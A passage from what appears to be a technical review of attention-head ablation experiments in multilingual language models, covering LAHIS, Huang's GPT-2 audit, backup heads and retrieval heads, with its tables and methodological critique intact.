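| Hindi list | 0.30 (+1.05) | 0.10 (+1.26) | 0.08 (+0.58) |
| Portuguese list | 0.05 (+0.15) | 0.30 (+4.20) | 0.06 (+0.43) |
| Korean list | 0.25 (+0.85) | 0.05 (+0.62) | 0.20 (+1.55) |
| Random heads | 0.02 (+0.06) | 0.03 (+0.37) | 0.06 (+0.43) |

Liu and colleagues present their matrix as raw increases in perplexity, which are misleading for comparing languages because the same rise in loss adds four times as much perplexity in Portuguese, which starts at 12, as in Hindi, which starts at 3. The raw increases suggest that removing the Hindi heads harms Portuguese more than Hindi and that the Korean heads are specific to Korean, but changes in loss contradict both conclusions. Comparing languages therefore requires converting the numbers to changes in loss.

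Heads are specific to a language only if they meet two conditions. Ablating them must harm that language more than any other (compare across the row), and it must harm that language more than ablating any other set of heads does (compare down the column). The Korean heads meet only the second condition. Ablating them does the most damage to Korean, at 0.20 against 0.08 and 0.06 for the other sets, but it damages Hindi even more, at 0.25.

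A summary statistic can hide this. Li and Subramani's specificity gap compares values within a column, subtracting the average harm to a task from removing other tasks' circuits from the harm caused by removing its own. The Korean gap in the example is 0.13, which looks good. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure called net, which compares values within a row, subtracting the average harm to other tasks from the harm to the target. A simple version of net gives the Korean heads 0.05, which is still positive because the small effect on Portuguese offsets the large one on Hindi. Subtracting only the harm to Hindi, the worst-affected other language, gives −0.05, which shows that removing the Korean heads harms Hindi more than Korean.

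Comparisons along a row have another weakness, because tokens differ in length between languages. A rise of 0.1 per token is a rise of 0.3 per word if words average three tokens, but only 0.15 if they average 1.5. Vaidyanathan and colleagues avoid such problems of scale by dividing each effect by the effect of patching every candidate head at once. The equivalent in a language study would be the selected heads' share of the total possible damage. Comparisons down a column don't need this correction, because the language stays the same.

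The row for random heads shows how much performance a language loses when any heads are disabled, and the researcher should subtract that loss from the other results in each column. The loss can differ greatly between languages. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports accuracy on school mathematics problems after disabling 50 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling random heads reduced accuracy from 73.2% to 67.2% in English, but from 48.0% to 14.0% in Swahili. Disabling the 50 top-ranked retrieval heads, which copy information from earlier in the text, reduced Swahili accuracy to 4.0%. This was a loss of 44 points, but disabling random heads had already caused a loss of 34. Without a separate control for Swahili, the experiment would have greatly overstated the importance of the selected heads, although accuracy after disabling random heads was already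 so low that it had little room to fall.

### Huang's audit of GPT-2 small

In *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, Huang (2026) checked the whole procedure on GPT-2 small, an early English model with 144 heads. Huang used a copying task in which each prompt listed four common words and then repeated the first three, and the model had to supply the fourth. Huang generated 200 examples and used half to select heads and half to test them. The control task was adding two numbers from 1 to 20, also with 200 examples.

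The first problem was in the code for switching off a head. A head's output has to be zeroed before it reaches the output matrix $W_O$, which mixes the heads together. In GPT-2 small, each of the 12 heads in a layer produces 64 numbers, and the attention block's output has 768. A programmer who instead zeroes the first 64 numbers of the block's output removes part of every head's contribution and leaves most of the first head's contribution in the other 704.

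The two methods gave almost unrelated results. Across the 144 heads, the correlation between their effects was 0.057, and their top five heads did not overlap. Huang found the faulty version in existing code, so other studies may contain the same mistake. Liu and colleagues apply their gates before $W_O$, which is correct.

Accuracy was also a poor measure. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying problems right and none of the additions. Its accuracy on addition could not fall, and on copying the probability it gave the correct answer could drop a lot without changing its answer. Huang therefore measured the change in the log-probability of the correct answer, which could show an effect on both tasks.

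With the correct ablation and the better measure, the ranking of heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (rank correlation 0.974). On the held-out half, removing one of the top five heads reduced the log-probability of the correct answer by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with 1,000 random sets of five heads, which averaged 0.029, and 1,000 sets from the same layers as the selected heads, which averaged 0.051. No control set reached 0.412. The p-value is $(k+1)/(B+1)$, where *k* is the number of control sets with at least as large a reduction and *B* is the number drawn, so it is 1/1001, or about 0.001, for each comparison.

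But the experiments did not establish that the heads were specific to copying. Removing them also reduced the log-probability of the correct sums by about 0.27, even though the model never gave a correct sum. The difference between the tasks was 0.139, and random sets of heads matched or exceeded it often enough to give a p-value of 0.078. Huang then committed to reporting the result of one more run, with 500 examples per task. Removing the heads again affected copying more than either control did, but the difference between the tasks shrank to 0.056, with a p-value of 0.274, whereas a real difference would usually become clearer with more data.

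On DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the selected heads again beat both controls, but this time they were also specific to copying (a difference of 0.492, p = 0.001). The audit therefore shows that heads can be important for a task, and reliably so on new data, without being specific to it, but it does not rule out specialised heads. The evidence is limited to two closely related models, one control task and one split of the data into halves.

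### Matched controls and held-out text

Huang's controls required no extra runs of the model because they reused the effects of removing heads one at a time. A study that removes 20 heads together needs a separate run for each random set, because the joint effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects. With one random set, the p-value cannot be below 0.5, and a p-value of 0.01 requires at least 99 sets.

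A control set should have the same number of heads as the selected set, preferably from the same layers. Four of Huang's five heads were in the first two layers, where removing a head changes the input to almost the whole model. The control must also exclude the selected heads, or they will be partly compared with themselves. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) goes further and leaves the 20 top-ranked components out of its random draws. This makes the control weaker and the selected components look better by comparison.

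Comparing chosen heads with random ones can change the conclusion of an experiment. Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, studied four heads in GPT-2 small that consistently attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences such as "The woman by the window is", they forced these heads to attend only to the window. On a scale where 1 means the model treats the woman as the subject and 0 means the window, the average fell from 0.94 to 0.72. This drop is not enough to show that the heads identify subjects, because the same intervention on other heads might have a similar effect. Timkey and Linzen therefore repeated it on 500 random sets of four heads. Measured by the probabilities of two chosen words, the random heads had a larger effect in 12.3% of simulations, so the result was not significant. It was significant when they used the probabilities of all possible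 next words, where random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5% of simulations.

Doing more harm by ablating the selected heads than by ablating random ones is weak evidence that the selected heads are language-specific. Most heads matter little for any language, so a list of generally important heads would also pass this test. A stricter control is to ablate heads that are equally important on average across all languages, or the heads selected for another language. Li and Subramani compared the circuits for different tasks with both random components and each other. Removing a task's circuit usually harmed the task more than removing random components of the same number and type. But it harmed the task only 0.7 percentage points more than removing other tasks' circuits with one scoring method, and 5.4 points more with another. Their circuits contained feed-forward blocks as well as attention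 heads. In the model they examined most closely, feed-forward blocks made up 14 of the 17 components common to all six circuits, so attention heads alone might be more specific.

Testing on new text matters because selection favours heads that scored high by chance. If no head had any real effect and noise in the scores had a standard deviation of 0.01, the top 20 of 1,024 heads would still average about 0.024 on the text used to choose them, but about zero on new text. The new text should come from different articles, because sentences from one article often repeat the same names and phrases.

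### Zero or mean ablation

The choice of what to put in a head's place also affects the result. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) splits a head's output into its average and its variation around that average:

$$\text{head}(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only $\delta(x)$. This difference matters especially for languages. For example, a head might add the same vector to every position in Hindi text, marking it as Hindi. Replacing the head's output with its average over Hindi text would change nothing, so the head would seem useless. Replacing it with zero, or with an average over many languages, would remove some or all of the signal. Researchers who use mean ablation should therefore state which languages they averaged over.

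Zero ablation and mean ablation sometimes give similar results. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads in Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for a set of school mathematics problems. Performance fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Thinking Sparks!*, however, used zero ablation partly because mean ablation often failed to distinguish between groups of heads. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to low-resource languages, found zero ablation harsher and less consistent. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, keeping one group of heads and zeroing the rest preserved 69.9% of the model's accuracy, yet removing that group reduced accuracy by only 5.6%. The paper suggests that other heads may duplicate the group's work, or that zeroing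 them may remove interference.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to see how strong each ablation is. They take a pair of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false one, and record a component's activation on each. If *m* is the midpoint of the two activations and $\Delta$ is the activation on the second prompt minus that on the first, then setting the activation to *v* gives a dose of

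$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of +1 leaves the first prompt's activation unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the prompts, and −1 swaps in the activation from the second. Suppose the activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. The midpoint is 4 and $\Delta$ is −4, so zero ablation gives a dose of −2, well past a full swap. If the average activation over the whole dataset is 4.5, mean ablation gives a dose of 0.25. Neither ablation removes exactly the information that distinguishes the two statements. Zeroing a head might also be a much larger intervention in Hindi than in English, because the head's usual output in Hindi is further from zero. Agreement between zero and mean ablation is therefore stronger evidence than a large effect from either one alone.

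### Heads that take over

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows how backup heads can hide the effect of an ablation in GPT-2 small. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives a drink to someone. The model should continue with "Mary", and three heads normally contribute most to that prediction. Before the softmax, the model's score for "Mary" is 2.57 points higher than its score for "John". Removing all three heads reduces the lead by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

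Backup heads can even reverse a ranking. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues patched heads in the same circuit, the backups scored 0.74 and the main heads 0.14. They then repeated the measurement while holding various later components at their values in the intact model, so those components could not compensate. This time the main heads scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

Scores from the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a useless head can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. LAHIS relies on gradients in the intact model, so it has this blind spot. Their solution is to measure each remaining head twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed:

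$$\text{comp}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here *S* is the set of main heads, $\delta z_u$ is the change in the model's output scores when head *u* is removed from the intact model, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change when *u* is removed after *S*, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of the change. A head whose effect grows once *S* is removed is probably a backup. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Applying it to a list of 20 Hindi heads in Aya-23-8B would take about 2,000 runs over the test text.

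Researchers disagree about what the backup heads do. Gong and colleagues describe them as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue that they are always active and counteract the main component, and that removing the component only stops this counteraction. They tested 81 downstream components in four models and found that 68 responded in proportion to the dose, 52 of them in the opposite direction to the main signal. The two accounts may describe some of the same heads. If a head contributes +0.4 by itself and −0.4 in response to the main head, it will have no net effect in the intact model and will look dormant. Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from judging whether statements are true or false, so it isn't known whether language-specific heads behave this way.

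Under either account, the effect of an ablation depends on how the rest of the model responds. If other heads compensate well for the ablated Hindi heads but not for the Korean ones, equally specialised heads will seem more important for Korean. Measuring the remaining heads again after ablating those selected for each language would show whether this has happened.

### A checklist for reading a result

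- Did the researchers zero the head before $W_O$, and did they check that the code changes only that head?
- Does the result survive a higher and a lower cut-off, and which languages did they compare?
- Did they select the heads on one set of texts and test them on another?
- Do the selected heads beat many random sets of the same size, preferably from the same layers, with separate controls for each language?
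- Does the matrix use changes in log loss, and does the claim hold along the row as well as down the column?
- Could the intact model do the test well enough for its performance to fall?
- Do zero and mean ablation agree, and which texts supplied the mean?
- If removing a head had little effect, did anyone look for backups?

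## Experiments that look for heads specific to one language

Before studying large language models, researchers looked for language-specific heads in translation systems and mostly found that languages share their important heads. In their LAHIS study, from late 2025, Liu and colleagues argue that some heads do specialise. Naufil's smaller experiment on one of the same models followed in February 2026. The evidence so far is fairly convincing that the heads LAHIS selects matter for their languages, but much less convincing that they matter for only one.

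### Earlier work on translation models and XLM-R

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, studied a model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English. They tested it on the same sentences in all five languages, with the same English reference translations, so differences in content could not explain differences between languages. To rank the heads for one language, they tried removing each head, discarded the one whose removal did the least harm, and repeated this with the remaining heads until none were left. Doing this for the 96 self-attention heads that process the source sentence takes 4,656 rounds of translation per language.

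About 30% of the model's heads could be removed with little effect on translation quality. Choosing which heads to remove from a ranking made for one language did not preserve quality significantly better than using a ranking made for all five, although the exhaustive procedure revealed some differences. One head ranked last for Korean but fairly high for the other four languages. Removing it raised the BLEU score, a 0–100 measure of overlap with a reference translation, by 0.03 for Korean and lowered it by up to 0.5 for the others. This head is almost the opposite of a Korean-specific head, since Korean translation does not depend on it.

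Which heads are important may depend more on the language a model writes than on the language it reads. *Breaking Down Multilingual Machine Translation* (Chiang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) trained translation models on 60 languages, scored the heads with Michel and colleagues' gradient method, and compared the scores for different language pairs using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. In the decoder, which writes the translation, the correlation averaged 0.97 for translation into English and 0.72 to 0.76 for translation from English into other languages.

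The encoder, which reads the source sentence, showed a weaker version of the same pattern. Its scores agreed less across translations from English into different languages (0.81) than across translations from different languages into English (0.87 to 0.90). A language model predicting the next word of a Hindi article reads and writes Hindi at the same time, so an importance score on running text cannot separate reading from writing.

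In 2023, Held and Yang also found more sharing than specialisation in XLM-R. They trained the model on English to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then computed Shapley values for its 144 heads on 512 examples translated into 15 languages. The values correlated strongly between all languages except Swahili. Removing the heads with negative values improved accuracy by 1.59 points on average, and using the English values for every language worked nearly as well. *Contributions of Transformer Attention Heads in Multi- and Cross-lingual Tasks* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) had also reported that removing some heads generally improved XLM-R and a similar model, multilingual BERT.

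The English values did not help with every task. When Held and Yang trained XLM-R to label parts of speech, no head had a negative value for English, so they could not use the English values to choose heads to remove. Yet removing 18 heads with negative values for Chinese improved Chinese accuracy by 12.4 points.

Swahili is the most interesting case for anyone studying Yoruba. One head, the fifth in layer 6, had a positive value for Swahili and a negative one for the other 14 languages. Removing it along with the other heads that scored worst for English left Swahili accuracy at 63.3%, compared with 63.4% for the intact model. Gains from the other removals could have masked a small loss, but the result does not clearly show that removing this head harms Swahili, as removing a Swahili-specific head should. The evidence better supports describing it as a head that interferes with the other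 14 languages but not with Swahili.

Held and Yang suggest that the head might respond to a rare pattern caused by poor tokenization. Swahili also had the least training text of the 15 languages, so they could not tell whether the language itself or the shortage of data made it an outlier. The same ambiguity would arise with Yoruba.

These studies do not rule out specialised heads in larger models. The ranking of 144 heads can be nearly the same for two languages and still differ for a few heads near the top, which is the part of the ranking LAHIS examines.

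### What removing the LAHIS heads did

In a paper published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Liu and colleagues tested Aya-23-8B, Meta's Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.1. The number before the B is each model's approximate size in billions of parameters. The thirteen languages were English, Spanish, Italian, German, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Thai, Hindi, Vietnamese and Indonesian. Only English, Greek, Japanese and Vietnamese were tested on all three models.

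They scored the heads on Wikipedia text, using hundreds of thousands of tokens per language. They then removed each language's selected heads and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text in the same language. In Aya-23-8B, perplexity on Chinese was 8.66 with the model intact, 8.94 without a random set of heads and 14.1 without the Chinese heads. The corresponding figures for English were 8.18, 8.26 and 9.57. The largest effect was in Llama-3.2-3B, where perplexity on Indonesian rose from 2.98 to 3.00 without a random set of heads and to 6.47 without the Indonesian heads.

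The logarithm of each ratio is the rise in loss per token, which is easier to compare. For Chinese, it is ln(14.1 / 8.66), or 0.49, compared with 0.03 for random heads. The table shows this rise for the selected heads, with the rise for random heads in brackets.

| Language | Aya-23-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 (0.01) | 0.18 (0.03) | 0.12 (0.02) |
| Spanish | 0.45 (0.03) | – | 0.46 (0.02) |
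| Portuguese | 0.34 (0.03) | 0.31 (0.02) | – |
| Italian | – | 0.33 (0.01) | – |
| German | – | 0.37 (0.03) | – |
| Greek | 0.19 (0.02) | 0.35 (0.02) | 0.22 (0.01) |
| Chinese | 0.49 (0.03) | – | – |
| Japanese | 0.22 (0.02) | 0.31 (0.04) | 0.34 (0.00) |
| Korean | 0.28 (0.03) | 0.33 (0.02) | – |
| Thai | – | 0.32 (0.04) | 0.57 (0.00) |
| Hindi | 0.34 (0.01) | – | 0.34 (0.01) |
| Vietnamese | 0.33 (0.01) | 0.27 (0.02) | 0.55 (0.01) |
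| Indonesian | 0.34 (0.02) | 0.78 (0.01) | – |

In all 27 comparisons, removing the selected heads raised the loss at least five times as much as removing random ones. This is strong evidence that the scores identify important heads, even though the gradient used to compute them is only an approximation.

English loss rose the least in all three models. The models may rely for English mainly on the general heads, which Liu and colleagues had excluded from the lists, or they may have more heads that can compensate for a removed one in their strongest language. Removing random heads raised the loss about as much for English as for other languages, which gives no sign that English is simply harder to damage.

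The result for Indonesian may be unreliable. The intact Llama model had a perplexity of 2.98 on Indonesian, much lower than on the other nine languages, of which Greek was the lowest at 4.78. Aya-23-8B had a perplexity of 7.20 on Indonesian. Different tokenizers may explain part of the gap between the two models, but very repetitive text, such as articles written from a template, would also lower perplexity. Heads that copy from earlier text would then matter more than usual and could be included in the Indonesian list. Repeating the test on Indonesian news would show whether the effect comes from the language or the articles.

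### Whether the damage stays in one language

The perplexity results show only how each list affects its own language. To examine specificity, Liu and colleagues present a heat map for each model, in which a darker cell means a larger rise in perplexity. They report that the diagonal cells are consistently darker and that, for almost every language, perplexity rises most when its own heads are removed.

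That comparison runs down the columns and tests only one of the two conditions for specificity. The other condition requires a comparison along the rows, where the published figures show that raw perplexity can be misleading. Removing the Hindi heads from Aya-23-8B raised Hindi perplexity by 1.19, which corresponds to a rise in loss of 0.34. Portuguese starts from a much higher perplexity, so an equal increase there requires a rise in loss of only 0.10. Removing the Portuguese heads raised Portuguese perplexity by 4.6. For the Hindi cell in that row to look equally dark, Hindi loss would have to rise by 0.95, nearly three times as much as Portuguese loss did. Removing the Portuguese heads could therefore harm Hindi considerably more than Portuguese without the heat map showing it.

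A dark diagonal can also appear when the lists for different languages are mostly the same. LAHIS chooses the heads whose removal it predicts will harm a language most, so if its predictions are even somewhat accurate, removing a language's own list should harm it more than removing most other lists would. Suppose the Spanish and Portuguese lists share 15 of their 20 heads. The other five on the Spanish list scored higher for Spanish, so removing the Spanish list will probably harm Spanish slightly more than removing the Portuguese list would. The same reasoning applies to Portuguese, so the diagonal would be darkest in both columns.

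The size of the difference between the diagonal and the other cells therefore matters more than whether the diagonal is darkest. Liu and colleagues report which heads are important in every language, but not how many heads each pair of lists shares. Publishing those counts, along with the full matrix as changes in loss, would answer most of these questions without running the model again.

### The random baseline and the choice of text

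Most of the high-scoring heads are in the lower layers, so a fair baseline would draw its random heads from the same layers. The paper describes the baseline only as randomly deactivating the same number of heads. It does not mention matching the layers or give the number of random sets tested, which may have been only one. If 20 heads were drawn at random from all 32 layers of Aya-23-8B, only about five would be in the lowest eight layers.

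Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected heads probably would not overturn the finding that the selected heads matter. In Huang's experiment on GPT-2 small, removing random heads from the same layers did less than twice as much damage as removing random heads from any layer. In Aya-23-8B, removing the selected heads raised the loss by 0.31 on average, about 15 times the 0.02 increase from removing random ones. But GPT-2 small is a much smaller model, and Huang averaged the effects of removing single heads, so the comparison is only a rough guide to what removing 20 heads together would do.

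A single random set of heads can also look specific to a language. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* reports that disabling 50 random heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the score on XQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, by 7.9 points in Chinese but raised it by 1.2 points in English and 2.2 in German. Seen alone, these results could suggest that the 50 heads served Chinese.

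Testing more random sets would have taken little extra compute. Liu and colleagues ran everything on one graphics card. If measuring perplexity on several hundred thousand tokens takes roughly half a minute, testing 99 random sets in ten languages would take about eight hours.

The paper doesn't say whether the scoring and test texts came from different articles. With so much text and such large effects, overlap is unlikely to explain the advantage over random heads. It would be a bigger problem for the specificity matrix. If the scores were fitted partly to the vocabulary of particular Hindi articles, the Hindi list would do more harm on those same articles, making the diagonal darker than it should be.

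### The general heads

Liu and colleagues tested the general heads on summarization, using 500 BBC articles per language from the XL-Sum dataset. They scored each summary with BERTScore, which measures how similar its word representations are to those of a reference summary. They left out Mistral-7B because it tended to answer in English.

Removing about 1% of the heads from Aya-23-8B lowered its average score from 78.5 to 66.2, a fall of 12.3 points. Removing the same number of random heads lowered it by less than a point. Removing the general heads from Llama-3.2-3B, about 5% of its total, lowered the average from 66.3 to 49.6, a fall of 16.7 points. The fall is given as 19.2 in the text of the paper, but the averages in the table match the scores for the seven languages, so 16.7 is the better figure. Llama lost about five times as large a share of its heads as Aya did, so its larger fall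 does not show that its general heads are more important.

Hindi was an exception. Its score in Aya-23-8B fell only from 85.7 to 84.0, while Indonesian fell by 20.4 points and Chinese by 17.1. Removing random heads lowered the Spanish score by 2.8 points, so the 1.7-point fall in Hindi could be due to chance. The heads removed in the Hindi test all ranked in the top 4% for Hindi, so ranking high for a language did not guarantee a large effect on a task in that language.

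This may be because other heads compensated in Hindi, because the removed heads matter for predicting Wikipedia text but not for summarizing news, or because BERTScore missed a decline in quality. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effect varies between languages and that "all languages" means only those they tested. It is safest to say that these heads score as important in every tested language and that removing them usually does serious harm.

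### Training the heads for question answering

The last LAHIS experiment adjusted heads instead of removing them. For each language, Liu and colleagues trained only the gates on the top 2% of heads, a total of 14 to 20 numbers, to improve accuracy on XQuAD. They used 200 examples for training and 800 for testing.

| Model | Intact | Random gates trained | Selected gates trained |
|---|---|---|---|
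| Aya-23-8B | 55.28% | 56.15% | 61.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.98% | 33.68% | 36.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.53% | 25.15% | 29.03% |

Across the three models, training the selected gates raised average accuracy by about 5 points over the intact model and about 4 points over training random gates. The advantage over random gates was sometimes very small. For Vietnamese in Llama-3.2-3B, it was 0.75 points, or six of 800 questions.

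The gains show that adjusting a few well-chosen gates can improve performance, but they provide little evidence that the heads are specific to one language. Liu and colleagues kept the general heads in this experiment to support performance on the task, and in Aya-23-8B these could account for up to half of the 20 gates. The improvement in Greek might therefore come mostly from heads that matter in every language. As before, the comparison with random gates may also reflect differences in layer, since adjusting a gate in a lower layer affects more of the model.

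A better test would train the gates on the Spanish list to answer Greek questions. If they worked as well as the gates on the Greek list, the gain would not depend on using the Greek list. Liu and colleagues also used the heads to influence which language a model attends to or writes, but this is separate from showing harm to one language.

### Naufil's search in the later layers

Naufil removed heads one at a time, which avoided the gradient approximation. The model was Aya-23-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, and GPT-3.5-Turbo marked its answers. The 500 questions, all about short passages, were the same in English and Hindi, so harder questions in one language could not distort the comparison.

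Naufil sorted the heads into four groups, according to whether removing them changed accuracy in English only, Hindi only, both languages or neither. A change in either direction counted, so the English-only group can include heads whose removal improved accuracy in English. The paper reports no minimum size for a change, no significance test and no repeat runs.

Testing hundreds of heads produces many apparent discoveries by chance. If none of the 384 heads had any real effect, a test at the 5% level would still flag about

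$$384 \times 0.05 \approx 19$$

heads in each language. With independent errors, about 18 of the 19 would appear in one language only and therefore look language-specific. The same test would leave about 347 heads in the group that affects neither language.

Naufil lists 31 English-specific heads but only 12 that affected neither language. Either almost every head in these layers matters, or the sorting counted very small changes as effects. The second is more likely, because Michel and colleagues found a significant effect for only eight of the 96 heads in their translation model. Even a change of one answer in 500 may have been enough to put a head in a group.

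Passing a significance test would require much more. Suppose that removing a head changes whether 20 of the 500 answers are right. If the head has no effect on accuracy, each change is equally likely to be for better or worse. To reach the 5% level, at least 15 of the 20 changes would have to be in the same direction, a net change of ten answers, or 2 percentage points. With a correction for testing 384 heads, at least 19 would have to be.

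Two of Naufil's examples suggest how chance could produce such changes. Asked which kind of uranium compound is more dangerous, the intact model correctly answered "insoluble". Removing any one of eight heads, spread over seven layers, changed the answer to "soluble". In the other example, removing any one of five heads corrected a wrong answer about a treaty. The model was probably nearly undecided on both questions, so any small disturbance could change its answer. This seems more likely than all these heads specialising in uranium or treaties. A few such questions in one language would be enough to make many heads look specific to it.

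GPT-3.5-Turbo may also make more mistakes when marking Hindi answers than English ones, which would add variation to the Hindi results. Naufil could have checked for both problems without generating new answers by splitting the 500 questions in half and seeing whether the same heads stood out in each half.

Naufil says the tested heads are in 12 layers, which matches the count of 384 heads, but the published lists name heads in 13 layers, from 20 to 32.

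Both studies used Aya-23-8B, but Naufil's experiment cannot confirm or contradict the LAHIS results because it tested only later layers, and most LAHIS heads are in earlier ones. Naufil also measured how single heads affected question answering, while Liu and colleagues removed about 20 heads together and measured perplexity. A useful follow-up would remove the heads on the LAHIS lists for English and Hindi one at a time, in the uncompressed model, and measure the change in loss in both languages.

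### Models that remain untested

The LAHIS experiments cover models with about 3, 7 and 8 billion parameters, all from 2023 or 2024, and Naufil's study covers a compressed copy of one of them. Neither study includes a larger or more recent model. Models that neither study tested include the 35-billion-parameter version of Aya-23 and Aya-23's predecessor, Aya-101, which was built for 101 languages.

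Larger models might contain more specialised heads. Kim and colleagues chose a larger translation model for their main experiment partly because earlier research had found that extra capacity led BERT to represent different languages more separately. The LAHIS results show no such trend. Across the four languages tested on all three models, the average rise in loss was 0.28 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 0.31 in the 7-billion and 0.23 in the 8-billion. These models differ in training data and tokenizers as well as size, so the comparison is weak. Testing several sizes from one model family would be better.

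## Heads shared between languages and heads that set the output language

The LAHIS results suggest that each language has some attention heads of its own. A rival explanation is that most heads have the same function in every language and a few control the output language. If so, the model would use mostly the same heads for a question in German and its Korean translation, and its processing would differ mainly when it puts the answer into words.

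Researchers can test this by checking whether the same heads matter for a task in several languages, or by trying to switch the language of an answer without changing its meaning. Both kinds of experiment have largely favoured the rival account, although most of the experiments used short, artificial tasks and few languages.

### Heads that copy from earlier text

Retrieval heads copy information from earlier in the text. To find them, researchers hide a sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only the needle answers. As the model writes each token of its reply, they record which position each head attends to most. A head scores a hit if that position is in the needle and holds the token the model is writing. The head's retrieval score is its number of hits divided by the number of tokens in the needle, so a head with 5 hits on a 20-token needle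 scores 0.25.

Wu and colleagues devised this score for English in 2024. Patel, Trivedi and colleagues applied it to English, German, Chinese, Swahili and Afrikaans in *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*. They took the haystacks from Wikipedia in each language, translated the same three needles with Google Translate, and averaged each head's score across 600 examples. A head with an average of at least 0.01 counted as a retrieval head for that language.

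| Languages in which a head qualifies | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Phi-3.5 (3B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 57.6% | 45.9% | 41.5% |
| Four | 14.8% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Three | 3.9% | 15.8% | 8.0% |
| Two | 10.3% | 14.2% | 13.7% |
| One | 13.3% | 12.0% | 25.9% |
| Number of retrieval heads | 203 | 183 | 212 |

The lists for the five languages have 117 heads in common, far more than chance would produce. Qwen has 784 heads, of which about 160 qualify in any one language. Five independent lists of that length would share 0.3 heads on average.

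The share of one-language heads is less reliable because the threshold is low. On a 20-token needle, each copied token adds 0.05 to a head's score for that example, so a head qualifies if it copies an average of one token every five examples. A head that averages 0.011 in English and 0.009 in the other four languages would count as English-only, although it does almost the same thing in all five. Also, if the model often fails to reproduce the needle in one language, every head will score lower in that language, and some that would otherwise qualify in all five will qualify in only four.

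With only three needles, small differences in translation could also matter. One English needle has a typo, "dive a car", in a sentence about what Mr Green can't do. The German and Chinese translations correct this to "drive", while the Swahili and Afrikaans translations use the word for "dive".

Most of the one-language heads in Phi-3.5 qualify only in English. They make up 20.3% of its retrieval heads, compared with 4.9% and 7.1% in the other two models. Patel and colleagues suggest that training on more non-English text leads to more sharing. Based on their estimates, Qwen was trained on roughly 8 trillion non-English tokens, Llama on 750 billion and Phi on 340 billion, and the models rank in the same order by their share of common heads. But Phi ranks above Llama in the proportion of its training text that was not English, at about 10% compared with 5%. Because the three models also differ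 in size and training method, comparing them cannot show whether more non-English text leads to more sharing. Size alone may matter little, since the shares were similar in the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5.

The choice of languages affects these results, as it did for LAHIS. When Patel and colleagues tested Qwen on seven languages, dropping Afrikaans and adding Hindi, Dutch and Arabic, the share of heads common to all the tested languages fell and the share specific to one language rose.

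The retrieval score only shows where a head copies from, not whether removing the head would harm German, or harm German more than Chinese. The one-language heads also don't perform a computation unique to their language, because copying is the same operation in every language. The scores do show that one kind of head usually works across languages, as the rival account predicts.

### Retrieval-transition heads

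In a second experiment, Patel and colleagues left the needle and haystack in English and had the model answer in another language. They looked for heads that attend to the English word while the model writes its translation. For example, a head would score a hit if it attended most to "walk" as the model wrote the German word "Spaziergang". They called these retrieval-transition heads and used the same threshold of 0.01. To find heads for English answers, they used Chinese source text.

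Another language model matched each output token to the needle. When a Chinese speaker checked the matches, about two thirds were correct, and the model had found nearly nine in ten of the real ones.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest retrieval-transition heads are mostly in the middle layers, while many of the strongest retrieval heads are in the last three. Only two of the top 15 heads on each list are the same for English, German and Swahili. Yet the rankings of retrieval-transition heads for different output languages are strongly correlated, typically at 0.61 to 0.95. So these heads seem to help the model move between languages in general, and few are specific to writing German or Chinese.

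Patel and colleagues then masked 25 heads at a time, using each language's own list, and tested the models on questions whose answers were in the same language as the question. The table shows averages over three to five languages. MGSM contains school mathematics problems and MMLU-ProX contains multiple-choice reasoning questions, both scored by accuracy. In MLQA and XQuAD, the model has to find the answer in a passage, and its response is scored by word overlap with the correct answer (F1).

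| Test and model | Intact | Random heads masked | Retrieval heads masked | Retrieval-transition heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM, Llama | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
| MGSM, Qwen | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |
| MMLU-ProX, Llama | 29.3 | 25.5 | 12.1 | 8.6 |
| MMLU-ProX, Qwen | 36.6 | 36.1 | 28.8 | 17.9 |
| MLQA, Llama | 41.8 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 31.7 |
| MLQA, Qwen | 17.5 | 18.6 | 13.0 | 9.4 |
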